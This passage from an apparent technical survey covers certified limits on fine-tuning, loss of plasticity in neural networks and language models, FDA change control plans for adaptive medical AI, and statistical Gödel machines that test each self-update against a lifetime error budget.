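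| Compressing again restores the room | Measured | This cost 0.80 points of average benchmark accuracy over five trials |
| The cycle can repeat without limit | Open | The scales grew by a third over nine compressions and had not levelled off |

The proved guarantee depends on storing the weights precisely enough. When Liu and colleagues stored the 8-billion-parameter model's weights in a 16-bit format, rounding pushed 37,443 of them out of their cells after one update. No weights left their cells with a 32-bit format. Liu and colleagues now freeze the few weights whose cells are too narrow for the 16-bit format.

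Only 16 of the 206 groups of experiments used more than one random seed, so most of the measurements come from single runs. The paper also lists eight claims that its authors withdrew after further checks.

A model can perform badly even when every weight stays inside its cell. Liu and colleagues took an update whose training had already failed and moved every weight back into its cell. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with about 12 for the released model. The cells also do not prevent forgetting. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had first learned, or 84.8% if each update also replayed earlier material. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage using the same kind of Fisher estimate as EWC, but the estimate was up to 383 times too low.

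The room for the weights to move also runs out over repeated updates. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each update left 78–85% of the room that remained before it. At 80% per update, only about 11% remains after ten updates. The model can hardly learn anything new by then, although every check on the file still passes.

### What separates these certificates from large models

SafeAdapt has to list every critical state. A language model's state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so a program can check only a sample. The margin for sampling error from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then gives a guarantee about average behaviour on similar texts. This is weaker than safety in every state and does not protect against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

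SafeAdapt also needs a rule for which actions are unsafe. In the Frozen Lake test environment, the rule is obvious because the agent only has to avoid the holes in the ice. The rule is harder to write for a language model, since a single word is rarely dangerous by itself and whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and why. A developer could train a second model to judge the answers, but the certificate would be only as reliable as that model.

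The bounds loosen with every layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks this can leave the early layers practically frozen. In their tests with language models, they left the whole model fixed and certified only a single linear layer that classified its outputs, for example as hate speech or not. That layer kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the old task, but they did not test whether the method would work on the model's own weights. *BARRIER* (2026), a method for removing unwanted knowledge from a model, avoids this accumulated loosening by applying intervals to each layer separately. It therefore directly bounds each layer's response, not the model's final answer.

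Even with tighter bounds, the box may contain no policy that is good at the new task, and the theorem in *SafeAdapt* does not rule this out. If the old and new tasks require different behaviour in the same state, no safe policy can do well on both, however large the box. But if the box is small only because the bounds are loose, a good and safe policy may lie just outside it. The developer would see poor results on the new task in either case, and so can't tell whether to look for a better certificate or give up the constraint.

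A less demanding approach is to estimate the risk of one training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, bound the probability that fine-tuning makes a language model forget a particular fact. They track the fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest alternative. Before the real run, they make a trial run and nudge the weights at various points to see how the margin responds. Their bound is

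exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

where a is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero in the trial run, V is the estimated variance, c is the largest effect of a single step, and R measures how much the responses change during the run. With a = 1, R = 0.2 and V = c = 0.05, the bound is about 0.6%. With R = 0.7 it is 44%, and if R is as large as a, there is no bound at all.

Su and Zhang tested this on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the full bound held in all 112 conditions. A simplified version that ignored R covered most facts but failed in 14 conditions. The full bound assumes that the margin responds almost linearly throughout the run, which nobody has verified, so it is not yet a guarantee for the model itself. Most runs lasted only 40 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a widely used and more elaborate training algorithm, the response stopped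 being linear after about ten steps.

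## Networks that lose the ability to learn

SafeAdapt and EWC restrict learning to protect old behaviour, but a network can also lose plasticity without such restrictions. After long training on changing tasks, it may learn a new task less well than a freshly initialised network would. This can happen without catastrophic forgetting, so a network that still does well on its old tasks may hardly be able to learn new ones.

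### Thousands of tasks and a walking robot

The best-known evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They took 1,000 classes of pictures from ImageNet and paired them to make a long series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. At every learning rate they plotted, by the 2,000th task it did little or no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

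In a second experiment, an 18-layer network received five new image classes at a time and kept training on the old ones, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it was less accurate, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

The third experiment used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode, so PPO's clipping does not protect plasticity.

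Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the failing networks had become inactive, the remaining units had become similar to one another, and the weights had grown. Weight growth alone can slow learning. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that in a network with normalisation layers, doubling the weights leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the gradient, the signal that drives each training step.

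### Why more training does not repair the network

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent cannot undo two of these conditions.

A network can lose some of its ability to learn when units freeze or become clones of each other. A common type of unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, slightly changing an incoming weight doesn't change the output. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it doesn't change these weights, and the unit is frozen. Units are clones if they have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They receive the same updates, so they remain copies of each other.

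The theorem assumes that frozen units stay inactive on all the data the network receives and that clones match exactly. New data can activate a frozen unit, and a little random noise can separate clones. In small networks, a single training step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. In vision transformers, the clones separated, but not by much.

Joudaki and colleagues also argue that ordinary training pushes networks towards these traps. Compressing what a network has learned into a few shared features helps it generalise on a fixed task, but leaves it fewer distinct features to build on when the task changes.

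### Continual backpropagation

Since a network starts with random variety and training uses it up, Dohare and colleagues add some back at every stage. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual and also does the following:

1. It scores each hidden unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average of the result.
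2. It exempts new units from replacement for a set number of updates, since they have had no time to become useful.
3. At a very low rate, it selects the lowest-scoring of the other units.
4. It gives the selected unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's outputs at first.

In the experiment with 100 image classes, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last 512-unit layer every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. It also beat the alternatives on the ImageNet tasks, and with it the robot with constant friction kept improving for all 50 million steps. The robot experiment also required a slight pull of all weights towards zero, because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

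The paper describes the network's plasticity as lasting "apparently indefinitely". This finding comes from experiments over thousands of tasks, and no theorem supports it. The experiments didn't test whether the network remembered old tasks it no longer practised.

### Which remedies hold up

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspected that standard tests exaggerate loss of plasticity by changing tasks abruptly. In one test, which gives every image a new random label at each task change, a small network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each task into the next in small steps, the network kept most of its plasticity, and smaller steps preserved more.

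They also compared several remedies on images and on artificial language tasks. For the language tasks they used a single block of T5, a small language model.

| Remedy | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling weights towards zero (L2 regularisation) | ImageNet tasks, for Dohare and colleagues; larger image networks, for Liu and Mou | A small image network with random labels, and both language tasks |
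| The same pull plus random noise (Shrink and Perturb) | ImageNet and language tasks | Only a partial remedy with 100 image classes; erratic with random image labels |
| Limiting how strongly each layer amplifies its inputs (spectral regularisation) | Language tasks | Erratic with random image labels |
| Resetting inactive units (ReDo) | Moderate help on images | Language tasks |
| Blending each task into the next | All the tasks Liu and Mou tried | Slight loss after 35 tasks in one test |

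Blending is hard to use in a deployed system because the operator does not control how fast the world changes. The most general version also requires storing old examples to mix with new ones. Abrupt change does not fully explain the loss of learning ability, since PPO's performance collapsed even on a floor that never changed.

Studies also disagree about common training techniques. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened the loss of learning ability. Joudaki and colleagues found that normalisation helps keep units active and that dropout can make artificially cloned units differ from one another, though dropout gave mixed results on a changing task. A remedy that works for one type of network therefore needs to be tested on others.

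### Does it happen in language models?

The most direct test is in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, from the company Zyphra. Researchers trained eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly the copy learned, and then discarded it.

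At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, because experience with other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The turning point came later in larger models, after roughly

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model thus delays the turning point by about 77%. The formula predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which reports worse results from fine-tuning 1-billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but no consistent decline in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion.

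The effect is real at this scale but small, and the turning point does not mark a collapse. The 314-million-parameter model's learning curve had improved by more than 1.5% before it began to worsen. The prediction for much larger models is extrapolated from eight small ones. Three of the models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the problem can occur without a change of task.

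None of the known warning signs reliably tracked the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. An operator therefore can't monitor plasticity by counting inactive units and has to measure it by training a copy of the model on something new. In this experiment, each test used 5 billion extra tokens for every 40 billion tokens of ordinary training.

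Researchers have tested remedies less often on language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that pulling weights more strongly towards zero during initial training helps models keep their ability to learn, but makes their predictions somewhat worse at that stage. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) covers models that become hard to improve by reinforcement learning after too much fine-tuning on examples. Its remedies are to merge the model with its earlier version and to reset selected units.

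### The three-interface diagnosis

A model's answers can be a misleading measure of what it has retained. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate the *backbone*, which turns text into internal features, from the *head*, which turns those features into answers. They measure forgetting and learning in three ways: by the trained head's answers, by a new classifier (a *probe*) trained on the backbone's features, and by how clearly the features of different classes separate without any classifier.

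The three measurements gave very different results. When models that generate text learned a series of tasks with no protection against forgetting, the scores for their answers on earlier tasks fell by about 87 points on average, which suggested that they had forgotten nearly everything. But probes could still recover most of the old information from most of the models tested. The separation of the features declined only moderately.

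Kim and colleagues then froze the backbone and retrained only the head. Average accuracy rose from 11% to 75%, compared with 96% for a model trained on all tasks at once. For three methods that replay old material or imitate an earlier model, retraining the head closed 96–99% of the gap. The head was retrained for each task before its test, so these figures measure how much accuracy is recoverable rather than what a deployed model would achieve. A more realistic version, with about one stored example per class, raised accuracy by 24 points on a 1-billion-parameter model.

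Their results on plasticity are less conclusive. In the backbone, methods that retained more also learned less, with an average correlation of −0.74 between the two measures. But both measures include the score just after learning a task, with opposite signs, so the correlation would be −0.5 even if the underlying scores were unrelated and equally variable. The task series were also only 5 to 15 tasks long, too short to show the slow decline that Dohare and colleagues found.

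LoRA restricts weight changes by leaving a model's original weights fixed and training a small addition. In one comparison on a set of banking questions, it disturbed the backbone's old features about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, but improved the features for new tasks less than half as much.

### Protection and renewal pull against each other

Methods that hold weights near their old values protect what a network has already learned, but they don't guarantee that it can learn anything new. *NORACL* (2026) derives that, for EWC in a simplified network of fixed size, the share of new information the network takes in is inversely proportional to the number of tasks so far. At the 50th task, that share is one-fiftieth of what it was at the first.

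Resetting units restores plasticity but can invalidate a certificate. Suppose SafeAdapt allows an outgoing weight of 0.5 to move by 0.1. Continual backpropagation would set it to zero, which is outside the certified box. SafeAdapt's clipping would then move it back to 0.4, undoing part of the reset. To keep the reset, the developer would have to compute a new certificate on the old task.

Continual backpropagation also risks losing rare but important behaviour, because it chooses which units to replace by scoring them on recent data. An example from 1,000 updates ago has about 0.004% of the weight of the newest one. A driving system might have a unit that matters only in snow. After a long dry season, that unit could have the lowest score, and the algorithm would replace it.

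*FIRE* tries to limit the damage by moving each layer's weights to the nearest values at which the layer neither stretches nor squashes its inputs. Its theorems show that the smaller the move, the less the network's features can change, and that the new weights limit several warning signs of plasticity loss. But the nearest such values may still be far away, and the Zyphra results show that the warning signs don't reliably indicate how well a network can learn. The method also assumes that the developer still has the old data.

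*Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (Javidnia, 2026) describes a safer kind of reset. The network contains spare modules whose outputs it multiplies by zero, so resetting one of them cannot change the network's behaviour. The algorithm recomputes its certificates before the module starts to learn. However, the number of spare modules is fixed, and once a module is in use, resetting it can change the network's behaviour.

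### Can one theorem cover both?

A network of fixed size can't retain everything and also keep learning forever. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the error caused by limited memory into a part due to information the system has forgotten and a part due to information it failed to take in. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) proves that retained and new information together cannot exceed what the parameters can hold. A useful theorem can therefore only establish how much old information a network can keep and how much new information it can learn.

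*Generalized Residual Closure* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an exact condition for a simple case, in which every effect is proportional to the change in the weights. The network can learn without disturbing its old duties if and only if some change in the weights reduces the new error and leaves all those duties unaffected. For example, suppose an old duty depends only on the sum of two weights, and the new error falls as the first weight rises. Raising the first weight by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 reduces the error and keeps the sum the same. If the new error also depends only on the sum, any change that reduces it disturbs the old duty.

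In this model, each independent duty removes one direction in which the weights may move, so a network with 1,000 weights can't change at all after 1,000 independent duties. In a real network, the effect of a weight change is proportional to its size only when the change is very small, so Li and colleagues require checking the old duties before adopting an update. Their condition also doesn't cover tasks that nobody has specified yet.

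Javidnia proves a bound for nonlinear networks, one update at a time. The algorithm first works out the step the network would take with no protection, then keeps only the part that is compatible with the protected behaviour. The change in that behaviour stays within a set budget, and

(improvement with protection) / (improvement without protection) ≥ ηκ/3

Here κ is the compatible share of the gradient's squared length, and η is the fraction of the compatible step that the developer requests. A larger η also permits more change in the protected behaviour. With κ = 0.6 and η = 0.5, the network keeps at least 10% of the improvement.

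The theorem requires a plain gradient step, which excludes popular algorithms such as Adam. The algorithm must also establish limits on the network's curvature before each update, and it makes no update if it can't. Unless the developer adds further assumptions, the protection covers only stored examples. In experiments that started from identical networks, raising κ did increase how much learning lasted in both image and text models.

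This bounds both retention and learning, but it does not rule out loss of plasticity, because it compares the protected update with what *the same network* would have learned without protection. If most of the units are frozen, that amount may be close to zero, and a network that learns 10% of it still learns almost nothing. Also, nothing prevents κ from shrinking as protected examples accumulate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a lifelong learner needs a way to relax obsolete constraints. Before relaxing a safety constraint, someone would have to establish that it is obsolete.

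## Medical software that changes after approval

A network's ability to keep learning is of little use in a hospital if the regulator has approved only one fixed version of it. A program that reads brain scans might improve if retrained on new cases from hospitals, but the regulator would not have examined the retrained version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires another submission when a maker changes a device after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Reviewing every update delays improvements, but without any review a maker could replace a good version with a worse one.

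### How small losses add up

One compromise is to let the maker adopt an update without review if a *non-inferiority test* shows that the update is not worse than the old version by more than a set margin. Some margin is necessary because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal. But the margin also permits *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials for a gradual decline across versions that each pass the test against the previous one.

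Suppose a program that detects strokes is right 90% of the time, and each new version is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last. Ten updates that each lose 1.9 points would all pass, but together they would lower accuracy to 71%. Real losses would usually come in smaller steps, because a test on a limited number of patients would reject most versions that close to the limit. But a software maker can propose new versions far more often than a drug maker can.

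Comparing every candidate with the original version would stop this decline at the second update, because that update would be 3.8 points below the original. But it would not protect later improvements, so a candidate at 88.5% would still pass even if the program had reached 97%.

### Six rules for approving updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated six rules for approving updates automatically. They let the maker propose any change, including harmful ones. A maker might do this to get a cheaper model, or to keep changing the product so that competitors find it hard to compare with their own. They scored each version on *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse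 on either measure and better on at least one.

Four of the rules are simple. "Fixed" never approves an update, and "Blind" approves them all. "Reset" tests each candidate against the incumbent, and "Baseline" tests it against the original version. Reset and Baseline allow a 5% error rate in each test but do not limit the total error across tests.

The fifth rule limits the *bad approval count*, the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The rule therefore tests a candidate against all of them, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. In the simulations, the rule had an error budget of 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 periods. Each candidate's tests use part of the budget until they drop out of the window. If the maker proposes one version per period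 and the rule divides the budget evenly, each candidate must pass at an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%.

The sixth rule limits the *bad approval and benchmark ratios*. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. The first ratio is the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the second uses the number of false benchmarks instead of bad approvals. Each demonstrated improvement therefore increases the number of errors allowed. With a limit of 0.2 and three new benchmarks in the window, the rule may make 0.8 bad approvals on average. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a maker could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

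They proved that the fifth and sixth rules stay within their limits if the patient population does not change. They also ran each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, which lasted 200 periods, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched roles each time. Each step was acceptable on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second, candidates improved for 15 periods, then alternately worsened and improved for ten periods at a time. In the third, the maker retrained a simple model on a growing set of data for 40 periods.

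| Rule | Declining candidates: final sensitivity | Rising and falling candidates: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limited bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limited ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

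Specificity followed the same pattern. When the candidates declined, Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7 points. Baseline avoided that loss, but when the candidates rose and fell, it approved about 42 updates and lost much of the earlier gain. The two rules with proofs did well in both simulations.

With growing data, every rule except Fixed ended at a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%, but the rules with proofs took longer to get there. Their average sensitivity was almost 10 points below Blind's and about 2 points below Reset's and Baseline's. Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules control bio-creep without greatly reducing the approval of good updates. That is fair in comparison with other kinds of test, but when most candidates are improvements, any testing substantially delays the gains.

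### Why real improvements become harder to approve

Because the budget refills, the proof covers one window at a time. Over ten successive windows, the fifth rule could make two bad approvals on average. A guarantee for the whole life of the device would need a budget that never refills. The error rate allowed for each candidate would then have to shrink towards zero.

For example, suppose that candidate number n is allowed an error rate of 0.2/(n(n + 1)), so that the rates add up to 0.2 over an endless series. The first candidate gets 10% and the hundredth gets about 0.002%. If the first test has an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement, the hundredth test, with the same number of patients, has about a 2% chance of detecting an equally large one. To restore the 80% chance, the maker would need more than five times as many patients. Statisticians call this loss of power "alpha-death",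 after the usual symbol for the error rate, and it also affects error budgets for self-improving AI. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic rule handle the updates in between.

The proofs are also of little help when a change in the patient population alters which version is better. In a simulation of this, the fifth rule finished with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a device that was never updated. Averaged over the whole run, the device that was never updated was 2.5 points better. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably constant before using their rules.

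### What a change control plan allows

The FDA proposed *predetermined change control plans* in 2019, and Congress authorised them in 2022. The maker submits a plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews both. If it authorises them, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another submission. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency asks for three documents:

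- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether people or software will carry them out.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks set in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

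A plan might cover retraining on more data, support for another make of scanner, an extra input such as the patient's age, or better performance for a group of patients the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a margin of the original's. If the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to market it for that purpose.

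The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version, which limits bio-creep. With a 2-point margin, a program that started at 90% could not fall below 88% unless a test gave a wrong result. But a program that had improved to 97% could still fall back to 88% in small steps. The fifth and sixth rules in Feng and colleagues' study would prevent this because they also compare candidates with the best earlier versions.

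US law also limits bio-creep from one product to the next. Most AI devices in radiology reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a further submission.

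The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. It keeps the three documents. An authorised plan does not give a device general permission to learn on its own, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises. In the 2024 text, the FDA was willing to consider plans for fully automatic updates and suggested that makers set boundaries for them.

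Few devices have a plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which uses data up to April 2026, counts 37 devices with plans, 34 of them in radiology. The FDA's own records may explain part of the difference, since its database and the individual device summaries did not match for 9 of those 34. These counts do not show how many updates makers have released under their plans.

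The public summaries of the radiology plans also left out continuous performance monitoring and the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans are partly confidential and may contain both.

### An update to a lung diagnosis program

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Under Fibresolve's plan, the maker developed a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and that falls back on the first version when these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, compared the two versions on the 300 patients from the original study in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

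Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 detected 34. Version 2 correctly cleared 191 of the 217 patients without the disease, and version 1 cleared 188. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the results are encouraging but do not establish an improvement.

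The plan allowed version 2 to be up to 10 percentage points worse than version 1 in sensitivity or specificity. Version 1 had a sensitivity of only 41%, so a 10-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it detects. The plan also required version 2 to meet the original study's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Absolute minimums like these stop performance from falling indefinitely over successive updates, though here they are low.

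The maker avoided a new clinical study by testing on the same 300 patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent validation. If a maker tried ten versions and released the one with the best score on those patients, the score would partly reflect luck. This concern is small for a single planned change but grows with each update tested on the same patients. The FDA recommends that makers who plan to reuse test data explain how they will prevent this bias. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing candidates only on newly collected data, so their proofs would not cover the Fibresolve test.

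### Changes fixed in advance under European rules

The EU AI Act has a similar but far less detailed exception. Providers must have a high-risk system reassessed after a "substantial modification", unless they defined the change in advance and documented it for the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A very broad description could exempt almost any update. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, so a change that is exempt under one law might still need a review under the other.

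Other countries may follow the American model more closely. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which regulators can use to develop their own rules.

European aviation guidance has been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covered models that developers train before approval and then freeze, but not models that keep learning in service.

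### A guarantee or only a procedure?

Change control plans are arguably only a procedure, because the FDA's guidance sets no margin, error rate or limit on the number of updates, and it is not legally binding. A maker could allow a 5% error rate for every update without an overall error budget. If an update fails its test for a reason unrelated to the plan, the maker may test it again. Rollback appears only in an appendix, where the FDA asks whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for it, "if applicable". The FDA also does not ask for technical proof that an update changed nothing outside its declared scope.

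The argument for calling these plans a guarantee is a legal one. Before authorising a plan, the FDA must conclude that the device, including every planned change, meets the legal standard for its type of approval. The maker must then meet the pass marks it set in the plan. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. These penalties give the maker a reason to check the conditions that a mathematical proof assumes.

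The legal argument shows that plans are enforceable, but the FDA enforces only what a plan contains. A plan could include a real stability guarantee if it required comparing each candidate with all earlier approved versions, setting an error budget and using new patients for every test. The guarantee would hold only while the patient population stayed much the same. The guidance does not require all three measures, and outsiders often cannot tell from the public summary whether a plan includes them.

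Even a strict plan protects performance only on the measures it names. These are fairly easy to choose for a program that decides whether a patient has a disease, but harder for one that writes free text, because sensitivity and specificity do not directly apply to a paragraph of advice. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before approval and monitor them afterwards.

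## Statistical Gödel machines and testing each update before adoption

The approval rules that Feng and colleagues proposed for medical software limit errors only within a window of time, because their error budget refills. A *statistical Gödel machine* (SGM) has a single error budget for all its updates. Each candidate update must show a gain over the current version on new data. The error rates of all the tests, however many there are, add up to at most a fixed probability δ, so the chance that the system ever adopts an update that is not an improvement is at most δ. But the system also rejects many real improvements.

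### Changing only on proof

The name comes from a design that required certainty. Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003): a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a searcher that generates proofs. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a *utility function*, which scores the machine's success over the rest of its life. It looks for new code together with a proof that

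utility of switching to the new code now > utility of carrying on as before

As soon as it finds such a pair, the machine switches.

Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, which might later find a better rewrite. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative. The proof also accounts for later self-changes, because both sides of the inequality count everything the machine will do afterwards. The machine could replace its utility function, but only if the replacement were provably better according to the current one.

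The Gödel machine cannot adopt an improvement unless it can prove it, which excludes nearly all improvements to learning systems. For example, whether a lower learning rate will make an image classifier more accurate depends on photographs that users have not yet taken. Schmidhuber replies to this kind of objection that the machine can use the axioms of probability, but it would still need a description of the environment precise enough to derive which version has the higher expected utility. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, consider such proofs unattainable in noisy, complex settings and replace them with statistical tests.

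### Evidence for one update at a time

Ten years earlier, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used statistical evidence to approve new policies in reinforcement learning. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

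The algorithm uses records of earlier policies to estimate how well a new one would perform. It weights each recorded episode by how likely the new policy would be to choose the same actions, relative to the policy that produced the episode. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and test it once on the rest, because a bad policy could pass by luck if many were tested on the same records.

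In a standard task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strictest version of the test could approve a better policy after 900 episodes, while a version that relies on an approximation needed as few as 50. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% on this task, against the 5% limit the user had set, and there were none in a grid world or in an advertising task built on real company data. But these experiments reused test records from one update to the next, which the theory does not cover.

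The guarantee also applies to each update separately. Thomas and colleagues first wrote that the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k updates was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% at the twentieth update and guarantees nothing from then on.

### The SGM protocol

Wu and colleagues published a substantially revised version of their method in September 2026. Its protocol has five steps:

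1. A proposer suggests a candidate. The proposer can be any person or program, and it may use development data and the results of all earlier tests.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the utility function and the choice of test.
3. The gate reserves an error rate for this attempt out of the lifetime budget. It never returns this share, even if the candidate fails.
4. The gate draws fresh data and scores both versions on the same items. Pairing the scores removes the luck of one version getting easier items than the other.
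5. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

A cheap screening on development data before step 2 saves budget, because only candidates that reach the test use any of it.

### Why the error rates only need to add up to δ

Let αₖ be the error rate reserved for attempt k. The theorem assumes that, whatever has happened before attempt k, a candidate that is not an improvement passes with probability at most αₖ. It also assumes that α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … never exceeds δ. Under these assumptions, the probability that the system ever adopts a non-improving update is at most δ.

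1. Once the gate has frozen both versions, the candidate either is a true improvement or is not, even though nobody knows which.
2. If it is an improvement, attempt k cannot produce a wrong adoption. If it is not, the probability of a wrong adoption is at most αₖ.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of any wrong adoption is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, and so at most δ.

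Step 3 holds however the events depend on one another, so the proposer can learn from every earlier result. The division from the medical-software example, αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)], is suitable because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the first K shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is less than δ. Dividing an error budget this way is an established method called alpha-spending, which *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) attributes to Foster and Stine (2008). Wu and colleagues apply it to a system whose adopted changes persist.

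If the utility function stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no version is ever worse than the one before. TRPO's theorem also guarantees that performance never falls, but only for very small policy changes. The guarantee here covers updates of any size because the gate measures the candidate's performance directly instead of inferring it from the incumbent's data.

### Testing by betting

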